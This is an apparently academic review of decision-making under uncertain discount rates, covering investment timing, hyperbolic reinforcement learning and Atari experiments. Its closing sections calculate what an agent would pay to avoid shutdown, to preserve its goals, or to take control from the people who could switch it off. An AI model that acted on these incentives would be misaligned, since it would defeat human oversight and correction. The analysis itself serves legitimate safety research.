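Compared with an agent that is sure its discount rate is 5 percent, the unsure agent demands 6 percent more before it takes the lump sum and 21 percent less before it expands. In each column, uncertainty moves the threshold in the same direction as a lower known rate would.

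Wei and Wei compare agents whose discount rates are the same at a delay of zero, where the rate equals the mean of the possible rates, and differ only in how fast they fall with delay. Wei uses a looser standard, under which one belief is more diverse than another if it gives at least as much weight to every future date. Even a fall in a *known* rate from 8.25 to 5.25 percent therefore counts as an increase in diversity. In the table, the rows for 5 percent and for 1 or 9 percent both have a mean of 5 percent, and both theorems cover that comparison.

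### Is it a taste for risk or a matter of timing?

Wei and Wei reconcile the two results by looking at risk. An agent that takes a lump sum swaps an uncertain future for a sure amount, so waiting means bearing more risk, whereas a firm that expands pays a fixed cost for uncertain profits, so expanding early means bearing more risk. On this reading, diminishing impatience makes agents take more risk in both models. Ebert and colleagues also describe the delay they find as equivalent to taking more risk.

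A third case in Wei's thesis counts against this explanation. An agent pays a fluctuating cost until it makes a single fixed payment that ends it, as a tenant might pay a changing rent until she buys her home. If the home costs 100, the formula for her threshold gives the same numbers as the capacity column. She buys when the rent reaches 9.3 a year if she is sure of 5 percent, and 7.3 if her rate may be 1 or 9 percent. Uncertainty about the rate makes her buy sooner, and buying *removes* her risk. (The thesis states that greater diversity would make her buy later, but its own formula implies the opposite.)

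The timing of costs and benefits explains all three cases. A mixture discount function gives more weight to distant dates than a known rate with the same mean. With a lump sum, investing brings the gain forward, so an agent that cares more about later dates is more willing to wait. With capacity or a home, the cost comes first and the benefits follow for years, so uncertainty raises the value of the benefits without changing the upfront cost. One unit a year forever is worth 20 units at a known rate of 5 percent. If the rate is equally likely to be 1 or 9 percent, it is worth ½ × (100 + 11.1) = 55.6. Uncertainty about the rate therefore tends to delay felling a tree and favour building a sea wall.

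### Worth building, but not today

An uncertain discount rate can lead an agent to favour an irreversible step but keep postponing it. Suppose building a wall means an immediate loss of 100 units of utility and a gain of 3 a year forever after. An official who was sure of a 5 percent rate would value the gains at 60 and refuse to build. If she thinks 1 and 9 percent are equally likely, she values them at 167 and wants the wall, but she would rather build it later. Postponing the loss for a short time is worth 5 units a year to her, because her average rate at short delays is still 5 percent, and she gives up only 3 units a year of gains. Judged from today, the best time to build is in about 14 years. If she keeps the same probabilities, she will reach the same conclusion every year and never build.

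Smooth pasting, the usual method of finding a threshold, can fail because of the same conflict. It picks the threshold at which the value of waiting joins the value of acting without a kink. With a constant discount rate, a kink would mean that the agent could gain by moving its threshold a little, so the threshold with no kink is normally the best one. But an agent with a mixture discount function cannot choose its later selves' threshold, so a smooth join does not guarantee that each self will want to follow the rule.

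In Wei and Wei's model, the method still works if and only if the profit at the threshold is at least the cost of a unit times the mean discount rate (a rearrangement of their inequality). If the profit is lower, the firm gains by briefly delaying the cost, as the official does.

The table with 1 or 9 percent passes the test, since 7.3 is more than 5. One of their examples, in which the rate is 5 or 15 percent with equal probability, also passes. For a unit that costs 100, the formula gives a threshold of 14.2, which is above the minimum of 10 implied by the mean rate. Another of their examples, in which the rate is 5 or 105 percent, fails because the formula gives 33.5 and the minimum is 55.

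In that example the rule fails on both sides of its threshold. Just above it, the firm would rather wait a moment than expand as the rule requires. Just below it, the rule requires the firm to wait even though an extra unit is already worth more than it costs. The firm would like a very short delay but not a long one, and it cannot be sure that demand will rise soon.

Wei proves that when the condition fails in the tenant's problem, the equations that should define an equilibrium have no suitable solution, provided the possible rates lie within a fixed range above zero. Wei and Wei trace the failure to the conflict between an agent's present and later selves, which is stronger when the agent's impatience declines faster. A rate of 105 percent a year is extreme, but the examples are a good reason to check any threshold derived from a mixture of very different rates.

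### Investors who foresee their own impatience

*Investment Under Uncertainty and Time-Inconsistent Preferences* (Grenadier and Wang, 2006) studies entrepreneurs with diminishing impatience. Uncertainty about the project encourages them to wait, but they may invest early to avoid what their later selves would do. Which effect is stronger depends on whether they are naive or sophisticated, and on whether the payoff comes all at once or over time.

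In their model, a new self takes over at random moments, and the present self applies an extra discount to everything after the next takeover. Averaged over the possible takeover times, the present self's discount function is a mixture of two exponentials. As Wei points out, a sophisticated entrepreneur therefore chooses the same threshold as an agent that is unsure which of two discount rates is its own.

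Yet Grenadier and Wang conclude that time inconsistency hastens investment, whereas Ebert and colleagues find that uncertainty about the rate delays it. The choice of benchmark seems to explain the difference. Grenadier and Wang compare their entrepreneur with a consistent investor who uses the lower of the two rates. Wei and Wei object that the entrepreneur would apply this rate only at very long delays, and that the rate at a delay of zero is a fairer benchmark. They prove for capacity that the unsure firm's threshold lies between those of the two benchmarks. The same is true of the lump sum in the table, where the unsure agent invests at 198, earlier than an agent sure of 1 percent (373) and later than an agent sure of 5 percent (186).

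The agent whose yearly discount factor is either 0.95 or 0.5 shows how much foresight can matter. Suppose it can collect a reward once, after any whole number of years, and the reward is worth one unit for each year it has waited.

| Agent | Year it collects | Value at date 0 |
|---|---|---|
| Updates on an unknown hazard, or can bind itself | 19 | 3.58 |
| Never updates, naive | 5 | 2.01 |
| Never updates, sophisticated | 3 | 1.47 |

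Through year 4, the naive agent plans to wait until year 19. In year 4 it values that plan at 4.40, more than the 4 units it could collect immediately. In year 5 it values the plan at only 4.63, so it takes the 5 units available. The sophisticated agent reasons backwards. It knows it would collect in year 5, so in year 4 it would compare 4 units now with 5 × 0.725 = 3.63 and collect. In year 3 it compares 3 units now with 4 × 0.725 = 2.9, so it collects then. Foresight makes it collect sooner and leaves it worse off by its original weights, because the naive agent completes more of the long wait.

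Foresight can help when the cost comes before the benefit, as with the wall that a naive official never builds. A sophisticated official knows that her later selves will be tempted to delay too. If she expected them to put it off for more than 39 years, she would build at once, because building now is worth more to her than building that much later.

### Rates that are too low or too high for acting now

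Even when an agent knows its discount rate, a higher rate can make it act either sooner or later. In *Interest Rates and Backward-Bending Investment*, Chetty (2004) considers firms that can learn about a project by postponing it, such as a drug company that could do more research before building a factory. A higher interest rate makes the factory less profitable, but it also makes delay more costly. A firm should invest now only if it expects a profit and the interest rate is higher than the percentage by which learning would raise that profit. Across many firms, investment therefore first rises with the interest rate and then falls.

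Suppose a firm can build a factory for 100 to make a new drug. The drug has a 95 percent chance of succeeding. A year after it is built, the factory brings in 132 if the drug succeeds and 90 if it fails. If the firm waits a year before building, it learns whether the drug will succeed and avoids building a factory that would lose money.

| Interest rate | Expected profit from investing now | Rise in profit from learning first | Decision |
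|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 28.6 | 1.9% | Wait |
| 5% | 23.7 | 3.0% | Invest now |
| 25% | 3.9 | 36% | Wait |
| 35% | Negative | – | Never invest |

At 1 percent, a year's delay costs so little that the firm waits to learn more. At 25 percent, the expected profit is so small that avoiding a possible loss matters more than investing a year sooner. Chetty suggests that this pattern may help explain why many studies have not found a clear fall in investment when interest rates rise. The model also predicts that a rise in the rate is more likely to increase investment where firms have more to learn, such as in new high-technology businesses.

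Chetty's firms know the interest rate and are unsure only about the project, but the example also applies to an agent unsure of its own discount rate. An agent sure that its rate is 13 percent would invest now. One that thinks its rate is equally likely to be 1 or 25 percent has the same mean rate but would wait, because it values waiting at 16.6 and investing now at 16.3. It doesn't need to find out which rate is its own, since it would wait under either. At 1 percent it loses little by waiting to learn about the project, and at 25 percent waiting avoids a loss.

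## How do reinforcement learners handle an uncertain discount rate or horizon?

A reinforcement learner usually doesn't know what every choice leads to, so it has to find a good plan by trying actions and observing the rewards. Most learning methods use a shortcut that works only with a constant discount rate. An agent unsure of its rate therefore needs either separate estimates of future reward for each possible rate or a way to track elapsed time.

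### The Bellman equation

A Markov decision process describes a task by its states, the actions available in each state, the chance that an action leads to each possible next state, and the reward for each step. A policy is a rule for choosing actions. It is stationary if it depends only on the current state, not the date. The Q-value of an action is the expected discounted sum of rewards if the agent takes that action now and follows a given policy afterwards.

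With a constant discount factor γ, the Q-values of the best policy satisfy the Bellman equation,

Q(s, a) = r(s, a) + γ × E[max Q(s′, a′)],

where r(s, a) is the immediate reward, s′ is the next state and the maximum is over the actions a′ available there. The agent needs to look only one step ahead, because the value of the next state already includes everything that follows. As Rawat (2026) explains in *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning for Economics*, dynamic programming and reinforcement learning both solve this equation. Dynamic programming requires a known model of the task, while reinforcement learning works from the transitions that the agent experiences. In Q-learning, for example, the agent moves its estimate for an action a little towards the reward it has just received plus γ times its best estimate for the next state.

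In the running example, the agent reaches a fork at date 1, where it can take 10 units or wait until date 3 for 16. If its yearly discount factor is 0.95, waiting is worth 0.95² × 16 = 14.44 at the fork, which is more than the 10 it would get by taking. The fork is therefore worth 14.44, and the position one year earlier is worth 0.95 × 14.44 = 13.72.

The shortcut fails if the factor is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.5. At the fork, taking is then worth 10 and waiting 9.22. A year earlier, they are worth 7.25 and 7.86. Moving back a year multiplies the value of taking by 0.725 and the value of waiting by 0.852, so no single γ discounts both plans correctly. An agent that looked only one step ahead would carry back the 10, the larger value at the fork, and miss that waiting is the better plan from date 0.

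### Why the most patient factor takes over

Feinberg and Shwartz (1994), in *Markov Decision Models with Weighted Discounted Criteria*, studied an agent whose objective is a weighted sum of several discounted totals, each with its own discount factor. An agent unsure which of several discount factors is its own has the same kind of objective, with the probability it gives each factor as the weight. They found that every stationary policy may fall short of the best policy by some fixed amount, even with finitely many states and actions.

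Suppose the choice between 10 units at once and 16 units two years later comes up only once, at an unpredictable date n. Judged from date 0, waiting changes the total by

½ × (4.44 × 0.95ⁿ − 6 × 0.5ⁿ),

because the patient type gains 4.44 units by waiting and the impatient type loses 6. This is −0.78 at date 0 and +0.61 at date 1, and it stays positive from then on. The best policy is to take the 10 units if the offer comes at date 0 and to wait if it comes later. A stationary policy has to treat the offer the same way at every date, so it cannot do both.

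Feinberg and Shwartz also proved that with finitely many states and actions, some optimal policy becomes stationary after a certain date, and they gave an algorithm for finding it. *Markov Decision Processes with General Discount Functions* (Carmon, 2007) restates the argument, which starts from the smallest loss that a single wrong action could cause under the largest discount factor. Relative to that loss, the most that could be at stake under the smaller factors shrinks every year. Once it is smaller than the loss, any action that is wrong under the largest factor is wrong overall. In the example, the loss is 4.44 and the stake under the smaller factor at date n is 6 × (0.5/0.95)ⁿ, which is below 4.44 from date 1. If the agent gave the patient factor a probability of only 1 percent, it would take the 10 units at any date up to 7 and wait from date 8.

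The smaller discount factors still matter when two plans are equally good under the largest one. In an example based on one of Carmon's, an agent earns 6 units per step where it is, or can give up one step's reward to move permanently to a place where it earns 8. With a factor of 0.75, both plans are worth 24 units. With a factor of 0.25, staying is worth 8 and moving 2.67. An agent that gives each factor a probability of one half therefore stays forever, however little weight the smaller factor has left. If the larger factor is 0.76 instead, moving is slightly better under it, and the agent stays for four steps and then moves. With 0.751, it stays for six steps before moving. Carmon points out that the closer the plans are to a tie under the largest factor, the longer the agent takes to settle on its final policy.

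In *Eventually-stationary policies for Markov decision models with non-constant discounting*, Carmon and Shwartz (2010) extended the result to a class of discount functions that are infinite sums of exponentials. Each of these sums has a largest discount factor, which is below 1. Sozou's hyperbola has no largest factor, because its exponential prior allows hazard rates arbitrarily close to zero, and so discount factors arbitrarily close to 1. The argument therefore gives no date after which a hyperbolic agent's policy must stop changing.

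Adding the date to the state turns the problem back into an ordinary one, as Feinberg and Shwartz explain in *Mixed Criteria*. The agent in the running example could discount every year by 0.95 and multiply the reward at date n by ½ + ½ × (0.5/0.95)ⁿ, which falls from 1 towards ½. The Bellman equation then holds again. But the agent has to learn separate values for the same situation at different dates, at least until its policy settles.

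### A hyperbolic value from many exponential ones

Fedus and colleagues avoid the need for a clock by learning many exponentially discounted values at once. They start from a hazardous decision process, in which each attempt at the task has a hazard rate λ that is drawn at random at the start and hidden from the agent. Each step then ends the attempt with probability 1 − e^(−λ), whatever the agent does.

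For any fixed policy, an undiscounted agent with an exponential prior over the hazard rate λ has the same Q-values as an agent that cannot die and discounts by Sozou's hyperbolic function. A programmer can therefore train an agent with hyperbolic discounting in a simulator that has no hazard, then use it in an environment that does.

To calculate the hyperbolic values, they prove a lemma. If a discount function is a weighted sum of exponentials,

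D(t) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)γᵗ dγ,

then the Q-value under D is the same weighted sum of the Q-values under each γ,

Q_D(s, a) = ∫₀¹ w(γ)Q_γ(s, a) dγ.

The proof substitutes the first line into the discounted total and swaps the order of summation, which is valid if the totals are finite. For the hyperbola 1/(1 + kt), the weights are w(γ) = (1/k)γ^(1/k − 1). If k is 0.05, w(γ) is 20γ¹⁹, so 64 percent of the weight is on discount factors above 0.95 and 18 percent is on those above 0.99. Each Q_γ obeys an ordinary Bellman equation, so standard methods can learn it.

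The lemma holds only if every Q_γ is computed for the *same* policy. If each Q_γ were instead computed using the best later actions for its own γ, the program would calculate a value of 9.36 for the running example from date 0. That figure includes the option value of learning the type by date 1, an option this agent does not have.

In practice, the program learns Q-values for a small number of discount factors and replaces the integral with a sum of rectangles. It places the factors closer together near 1, where most of the weight lies, but keeps the largest below 1 because learning becomes unstable as the factor approaches 1. One neural network produces all the Q-values, processing the agent's observations once and then doing a small extra calculation for each factor.

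### Choosing a path

Fedus and colleagues tested the method in Pathworld, where the agent chooses once among several paths and follows its choice until it reaches the end or dies. Path i takes i² steps and gives a reward of i at the end. The hazard has an exponential prior with a mean of 0.05 per step, so path i has an expected reward of i/(1 + 0.05i²). The table compares this with the values under two constant discount factors.

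| Path | Steps | Expected reward | Value at γ = 0.975 | Value at γ = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 4 | 1.67 | 1.81 | 1.63 |
| 3 | 9 | 2.07 | 2.39 | 1.89 |
| 4 | 16 | 2.22 | 2.67 | 1.76 |
| 5 | 25 | 2.22 | 2.66 | 1.39 |
| 8 | 64 | 1.90 | 1.58 | 0.30 |

An agent that assumed the mean hazard would use a discount factor of about 0.95 and choose path 3, although paths 4 and 5 are better. With a factor of 0.975, the agent would choose path 4, which is a correct choice, but it would still value the paths incorrectly. If only paths 2 and 8 were open, it would choose path 2 and receive 0.24 units less on average than it would from path 8.

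The experiment measured the average squared error of each agent's values over all the paths. It also included agents with the wrong k, and an environment whose hazard was drawn from a uniform distribution with the same mean.

| True distribution of the hazard | Agent's discounting | Error |
|---|---|---|
| Exponential | Hyperbola, k = 0.05 | 0.002 |
| Exponential | Hyperbola, k = 0.1 | 0.493 |
| Exponential | Hyperbola, k = 0.025 | 0.814 |
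| Exponential | Hyperbola, k = 0.2 | 1.281 |
| Exponential | Best constant factor tried | 0.566 |
| Uniform | Hyperbola, k = 0.05 | 0.235 |
| Uniform | γ = 0.975 | 0.266 |
| Uniform | γ = 0.95 | 0.470 |
| Uniform | γ = 0.99 | 4.029 |

With the right prior, the approximation is almost exact. Fedus and colleagues conclude that hyperbolic discounting is better even when the prior is wrong, but the table supports this only in part. A constant factor of the right size does better than a hyperbola whose k is half or four times the true value, and it is nearly as good as the hyperbola with a uniform hazard. Accurate values also don't guarantee good decisions. When every path is open, an agent with k = 0.1 would choose path 3, while the agent with a constant factor of 0.975 would choose path 4.

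### Playing Atari games

Fedus and colleagues then added their method to Rainbow, a strong program for playing Atari games. The hyperbolic version improved on Rainbow in 14 of 19 randomly selected games, sometimes by a large margin. To find out why, they built another version that learned the same range of Q-values but chose its actions with a single constant discount factor. It did almost as well as the hyperbolic version, and the difference was not significant.

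The gains therefore came from learning about many horizons rather than from choosing hyperbolically. A network that predicts rewards over several horizons probably learns a more useful representation of the game, whichever prediction it acts on. The extra predictions also improved a simpler program, C51, in 9 of 10 games. But they combined poorly with Rainbow's rule for replaying the most informative past experiences, and performance fell in 4 of 10 games.

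The result is unsurprising because Atari games, as the paper notes, have little hazard of the kind its theory describes. The main source of randomness is that the game sometimes repeats the player's previous action. An agent has no reason to prepare for an unknown risk of ending if it faces hardly any such risk.

### What happens at the next decision

The agent in Pathworld chooses only once, so the experiment cannot show how an agent should choose again after surviving for a while. Suppose that paths 4 and 5 share their first 16 steps, and that path 5, the longer one, pays 5.4 units instead of 5. At the start, path 4 is worth 4/1.8 = 2.22 and path 5 is worth 5.4/2.25 = 2.40, so the agent should plan to take path 5.

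An agent that updates its prior after surviving those 16 steps discounts the remaining nine by a factor of 1/1.25. It values the long path at 4.32 units and stopping at 4, so it keeps going. The method of Fedus and colleagues uses the same weights w(γ) at every step, which restarts the hyperbolic discounting each time. An agent using it discounts the nine steps by 1/1.45, values the long path at 3.72, and stops. Since the hazard is real, restarting lowers the agent's expected reward, measured from the start, by 0.18 units.

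Schultheis and colleagues object that this method's values and policy don't change over time. If the weights express a taste that survival doesn't change, restarting correctly describes the agent's preferences at each step, but the agent is then naive.

Lamont, Aslanides and colleagues (2017) implemented a naive agent of this kind in *Generalised Discount Functions applied to a Monte-Carlo AIμ Implementation*. AIμ is a theoretical agent that already knows how its environment works and chooses the plan with the highest expected discounted reward. In their test, the agent could collect a reward of 4 units at any step, or take another action six times in a row for a reward of 1,000. Over 200 steps, always taking the small reward earned 792 units, and always pursuing the large one earned 33,000.

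With a constant discount factor, the agent always followed its plans. It took the small rewards when the factor was 0.4 or less and pursued the prize when the factor was 0.6 or more. With hyperbolic discounting and a parameter κ of 1.8, it planned at each of 200 steps to take 4 units now and set out for the prize at the next step, but it never set out.

This is a vivid example of procrastination, but the parameters don't fit the discount function in the paper. With weights of 1/(1 + κt) and κ = 1.8, setting out at once should be worth about 100 units and waiting one step about 89. Procrastination should begin only when κ reaches about 8. The paper also reports that the agent became more far-sighted as κ rose, although a higher κ means steeper discounting. Errors in the program's value estimates, which come from sampling possible sequences of actions, may have affected the results. The experiment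 is therefore poor evidence about *which* hyperbolic discount functions cause procrastination.

Another agent in the same study weighted a reward at step t by t^(−1.01), where t counts steps since the agent started. This makes it time consistent and more patient with age. At age s, it gives a reward d steps away a weight of (1 + d/s)^(−1.01) relative to an immediate one. An agent with a gamma prior of shape 1.01 would discount the same way if it updated on its survival and now expected a hazard of 1.01/s. The agent in the study took the small rewards for about 100 steps, then began to mix in trips for the prize, and by the end pursued only the prize. It earned 15,412 units. The theory predicts a shift in this direction, but by the formula the agent should have pursued the prize from the first step.

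### Giving the agent a clock

A time-dependent Bellman equation removes the need to restart. It replaces the constant γ with the factor for the current step,

Q_t(s, a) = r(s, a) + [D(t + 1)/D(t)] × E[max Q_(t+1)(s′, a′)].

In the running example, the factors for the second and third years are 0.795 and 0.852. At the fork, waiting is therefore worth 16 × 0.795 × 0.852 = 10.84, the same as for an agent that updates on its survival, and the agent keeps to its plan. The equation also covers uncertain horizons that no average of exponentials can represent, such as a deadline equally likely to fall in any of ten periods.

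Schultheis and colleagues developed the version for continuous time, in which a robot arm, for example, moves smoothly and not in steps. If h(t) is the hazard that the agent expects after surviving to time t, the value V of its situation satisfies

h(t) × V = max [reward + gain in V from time passing + expected gain in V from moving],

where the maximum is over the agent's actions. With a known constant hazard, V does not depend on time and the middle term disappears.

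Suppose an agent receives one unit of reward a year for as long as it survives, and has a gamma prior over its hazard with a mean of 5 percent a year and a shape of 2. Its future is worth 40 units at the start and one unit more with each year it survives. The left side of the equation is initially 0.05 × 40 = 2, and the right side is also 2, the sum of one unit of reward and one unit of gain from time passing. After 20 years, the expected hazard is 3.3 percent, the future is worth 60 units, and both sides still equal 2. An agent that knew its hazard was 5 percent would value its future at 20 units at every age.

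Such equations rarely have a solution that one can write down, so Schultheis and colleagues trained a neural network to approximate V from the state and the time. The program picks random states and times, measures how far the two sides of the equation differ, and adjusts the network to reduce the difference. Unlike Q-learning, this method requires a model of how the environment works. They tested it on two simulated problems and also showed how an observer could estimate an agent's discount function from its decisions.

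### Does consistency improve play?

*Decoupling Time and Risk* (Moghimi, Coache and Ku, 2026) combines the clock with the approach of Fedus and colleagues. Its agent also learns a separate Q-value for each discount factor, but at step t it multiplies the original weight on each factor γ by γᵗ and rescales the weights to add up to 1. Bayes' rule gives the same adjustment for an agent that has survived t steps.

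They compared four other agents with theirs on 50 Atari games. All the hyperbolic agents used ten factors and a k of 0.05.

| Compared with | Games in which the consistent agent scored higher | Median improvement |
|---|---|---|
| Hyperbolic agent that restarts at every step | 39 | 18.1% |
| The same agent with the time as an input | 33 | 8.0% |
| Agent that learns ten factors but acts on the largest | 36 | 17.0% |
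| Agent with a single factor of 0.99 | 40 | 51.3% |

Moghimi and colleagues attribute the gains to time consistency. The improvement shrinks by more than half when the restarting agent also receives the time as an input, so some of the benefit comes from that input. Each agent played only three runs of each game, with 40 million frames of training instead of the standard 200 million.

The coarse approximation may also have put the restarting agents at a disadvantage. By the paper's formula, the smallest of the ten discount factors is zero and has about a third of the weight. At every step of the game, a restarting agent therefore values a reward one step away at only 65 percent of an immediate one, while the true hyperbola would give 95 percent. The consistent agent has this problem only at the first step, because it then multiplies the weight on this factor by zero. A comparison with many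 more factors would show how much of the gain remains.

The scores also do not directly measure any of these agents' objectives. They add up a game's rewards without hyperbolic discounting, so an agent can score well by being more patient than its discount function requires. The consistent agent gets more patient as a game goes on, which could help explain its score. But it also beat the agent that always acted on the largest discount factor, which is some evidence that patience is not the whole explanation.

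If the weights express a taste rather than a hazard, adjusting them in this way treats the start of the game as a special date. An agent that acts continuously for years may not have as obvious a beginning as a game does, so its designer would have to choose a start date.

### When the agent also dislikes risk

Moghimi and colleagues also make their agent sensitive to risk. An agent that judges its total discounted reward from the start may need to remember how much it has already collected, because a good start can change which risks are worth taking later. The program therefore adds the time and a running total of rewards to the state. It learns the full distribution of future rewards, not just the average, and works backwards from a known last date.

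In a small example, the agent crosses a grid to one of six targets. Target 1 is two moves away, target 2 is four, and so on. The nearest two give either a large reward or nothing, target 4 always gives 20 units, and target 6 gives either 40 or 30. The table shows which target is best.

| Attitude to risk | Discount factor of 0.8 | Hyperbola 1/(1 + t) |
|---|---|---|
| Neutral | 2 | 1 |
| Moderately averse | 3 | 5 |
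| Strongly averse | 4 | 6 |

Hyperbolic discounting makes the risk-neutral agent choose a nearer target and the risk-averse agents choose farther ones. The hyperbolic curve falls faster than the exponential curve over the first few steps, which favours the nearest gamble. Later it falls more slowly, so a risk-averse agent loses less by continuing to a safer target.

This treatment separates time from risk. That is appropriate if discounting reflects a preference for earlier rewards, but not if it reflects a hazard, because dying is then one of the risks. In Pathworld, an agent that discounted hyperbolically and treated the discounted reward as certain would choose path 4 or 5, however risk-averse it was. But path 5 has a 44 percent chance of yielding 5 units and otherwise yields nothing. An agent with the moderate risk aversion in the table would value path 5 at 1.05 certain units, path 4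 at 1.31 and path 3 at 1.53, so it should choose path 3.

### Many discount factors in the brain

The idea of learning with many discount factors appeared earlier in neuroscience. Researchers have long modeled animal learning using a reinforcement learner's errors in predicting rewards. The standard model discounts exponentially, whereas people and animals seem to discount hyperbolically. Fedus and colleagues describe a solution that Zeb Kurth-Nelson and David Redish proposed in 2009, in which the brain contains many small learners that each have a constant discount factor and vote on what to do. Together, the learners reproduce hyperbolic choices well in simulations of experiments that adjust a reward's delay until an animal is indifferent between two options.

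Kurth-Nelson and Redish's model is consistent with brain-imaging studies, including one from 2004 in which predicting immediate and future rewards involved different circuits. This evidence makes it plausible that a brain calculates with several discount factors at once, but it is much weaker evidence that the brain is *uncertain* about its discount rate. A population of learners with different fixed factors, like the couple Constantine and Patience, produces the same average as a single learner with a prior over one factor. An experimenter could tell the two apart by testing whether the patient learners count for more as an animal survives in a place with an unknown hazard, as they should if the animal is learning about the hazard but not if its mixture of learners is fixed.

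## Does an uncertain horizon make an agent seek survival and power?

An agent that might be patient has much more to gain from surviving than one that is sure of the same average discount factor. Suppose each receives one unit of reward every year, starting now. An agent that thinks yearly factors of 0.95 and 0.5 are equally likely values this stream at 11 units, while an agent sure of the average, 0.725, values it at 3.6. The table shows how much value each agent gains if every factor rises by 0.01.

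| Yearly factor | Value of the stream | Value after the rise | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 20 | 25 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 2 | 2.04 | 0.04 |
| 0.95 or 0.5, equally likely | 11 | 13.52 | 2.52 |
| 0.725 for certain | 3.64 | 3.77 | 0.14 |

If the factors are yearly chances of survival, the rise could come from a safeguard that cuts the yearly risk of ending from 5 to 4 percent or from 50 to 49 percent, depending on which factor is true. The unsure agent should give up as much as 2.5 units for it, about 18 times as much as an agent sure of the average factor should. The value of the stream rises with γ at a rate of 1/(1 − γ)², which is 400 at a factor of 0.95 and only 4 at 0.5, so more than 99 percent of the expected gain comes from the possibility that the factor is 0.95. The agent should therefore accept the trade even though the safeguard has an even chance of being nearly useless.

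How much uncertainty raises a safeguard's value depends on the kind of safeguard. One that removes a fifth of any risk, cutting 5 percent to 4 and 50 percent to 40, is worth 2.75 units to the unsure agent and 0.91 to the agent sure of the average, so uncertainty only triples its value. With a gamma prior of shape 2 and a mean hazard of 5 percent, removing a fifth of the hazard is worth 10 units, twice as much as with a known hazard of 5 percent. With an exponential prior the gain is infinite, which is a good reason not to take that prior literally when deciding how much to spend on safety.

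### Changing the world or changing oneself

These gains are real only if the factors describe a hazard. An agent can reduce a hazard by acting on the world, as the traveller does by paying for a safer road, and it then collects more reward. If the factors describe a taste, a higher factor brings no extra reward, because the agent would receive the same unit every year and only give the later ones more weight.

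An agent can raise such a factor only by changing itself. Gary Becker and Casey Mulligan modelled this in *The Endogenous Determination of Time Preference* (1997), where people spend time and effort making future pleasures more vivid to themselves, for instance through schooling, and become more patient as a result. This effort benefits them more when they expect a better and longer future, so wealth and good health can make people more patient.

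Becker and Mulligan count extra weight on the future as a benefit in itself. An agent that judges this extra weight by its present preferences would want it only for its effect on later choices. In the running example, an agent unsure of its time preference would give up to 0.61 units to bind itself to waiting for the 16 units. Becoming the patient type before date 1 would be worth the same amount, because the agent would then wait without being bound.

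A patient agent might also protect its patience. If the patient type expected to turn impatient before date 1, it would expect to take the 10 units, a loss of 4.2 units by its present weights. It would therefore give up as much as 4.2 units to stay patient. Gallow finds in *Instrumental Divergence* that even an agent with randomly chosen desires has some bias towards preserving them. Southan, Ward and Semler deny in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals. The calculation assumes that the agent should judge its later choices by its present weights, so it does not settle their dispute.

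Uncertainty about its own time preference can still lead an agent to guard against hazards in the world. Suppose the agent's yearly discount factor is equally likely to be 0.95 or 0.5, and it faces a 1 percent risk of being shut down each year. Removing that risk raises the value of a stream of one unit a year by 3.19 units at 0.95 and by 0.02 at 0.5. The average gain is 1.6 units, against 0.09 for an agent certain that its factor is the average of the two. The patient case again accounts for nearly all of the gain, but this time the agent can benefit without changing its time preference.

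### What survival teaches an agent about its own safety

If the factors are chances of survival, the safeguard that adds 0.01 to each becomes more valuable the longer the agent survives. Its value rises from 2.5 units to 3.3 after one year and almost 5 after ten, because survival is evidence for the lower hazard, where the safeguard does the most good.

Surviving has the opposite effect on an agent that thinks it may already be perfectly safe. *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (Martin, Everitt and Hutter, 2016) studies AIXI, a theoretical agent that considers every computable environment and gives simpler ones more weight. The probabilities AIXI assigns to its possible next observations can add up to less than 1. Martin and colleagues interpret the missing probability as AIXI's estimate of the chance that it is about to die, after which it would observe nothing and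 take no actions.

They compare a risky environment with a safe copy of it, in which the missing probability is spread over the possible observations. Each time AIXI survives a step that carried a risk of death, Bayes' rule shifts its belief from the risky environment towards the safe copy. Only death could be evidence for the risky environment, and AIXI cannot learn from its own death. Along the path it takes, its estimate of the risk eventually falls to zero, whatever the true risk is.

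Suppose, with invented figures, that an agent has a known taste factor of 0.95 and thinks its yearly risk of dying is equally likely to be 5 percent or zero. A device that removed the risk would add 9.7 units to the value of the agent's stream if the risk is 5 percent, and nothing if it is zero.

| Years survived | Probability of the risky case | Most it would pay for the device |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 4.87 |
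| 20 | 26% | 2.57 |
| 100 | 0.6% | 0.06 |

If the risk is real, the agent grows careless only because it has been lucky. Its reasoning is still sound, since an agent with a 5 percent yearly risk has only a 0.6 percent chance of lasting a century, and most agents that last that long would be safe ones. But a designer who knows the risk is real should not expect a surviving agent to know it too.

An agent's survival is evidence only about the risks it has taken. Martin and colleagues describe an agent that can either stay safely where it is or jump off a cliff. It never jumps, so it gets no evidence about whether jumping is fatal and can go on believing that it is. An agent can therefore be confident that it will survive on its present course and still avoid every other course because it believes the alternatives are dangerous.

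The sign of its rewards determines whether the agent wants to survive. Martin and colleagues prove that an agent of this type behaves as if death were an endless state with a reward of zero. If it knows its environment and all its rewards are negative, it chooses certain death whenever it can. For example, if every reward in the stream is reduced by 1.5 units, the agent gets −0.5 a year. The stream is then worth −10 if the agent is patient and −1 if it is impatient, or −5.5 on average, so the agent would rather be shut down. The patient possibility again accounts for most of the average, but this time it favors shutdown.

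Subtracting a constant from every reward normally leaves an agent's choices unchanged, but here it can change them because the reward for being dead stays at zero. Martin and colleagues tentatively suggest that designers could use this to build an agent that destroys itself once it becomes capable enough, though they warn that such an agent would pose its own dangers.

### What an agent would pay to avoid shutdown

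Saklakov (2026), in *Formal Analysis of AGI Decision-Theoretic Models and the Confrontation Question*, gives a formula for when an agent gains by removing the people who might switch it off. The agent earns r a year and faces a yearly probability p of shutdown. It can instead spend one year taking control, at a cost C, after which nobody can stop it. It gains by doing so if

γr/(1 − γ) − r/(1 − γ(1 − p)) > C.

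The left side is the most it would pay. The table sets r at 1 and p at 1 percent.

| Discount factor | Accepts the risk | Takes control | Most it would pay |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 50.3 | 99 | 48.7 |
| 0.95 | 16.8 | 19 | 2.2 |
| 0.95 or 0.5, equally likely | 9.4 | 10 | 0.6 |
| 0.725 for certain | 3.5 | 2.6 | Nothing |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1 | Nothing |

An agent sure of the average discount factor would not give up even one year's reward to take control. The unsure agent would, so uncertainty about the factor changes its decision. But it would give up very little more than that, and Saklakov assumes that the attempt always succeeds. If failure means immediate shutdown, the unsure agent needs at least a 94 percent chance of success, even if it gives up only the year's reward, while an agent with a factor of 0.99 needs only 51 percent.

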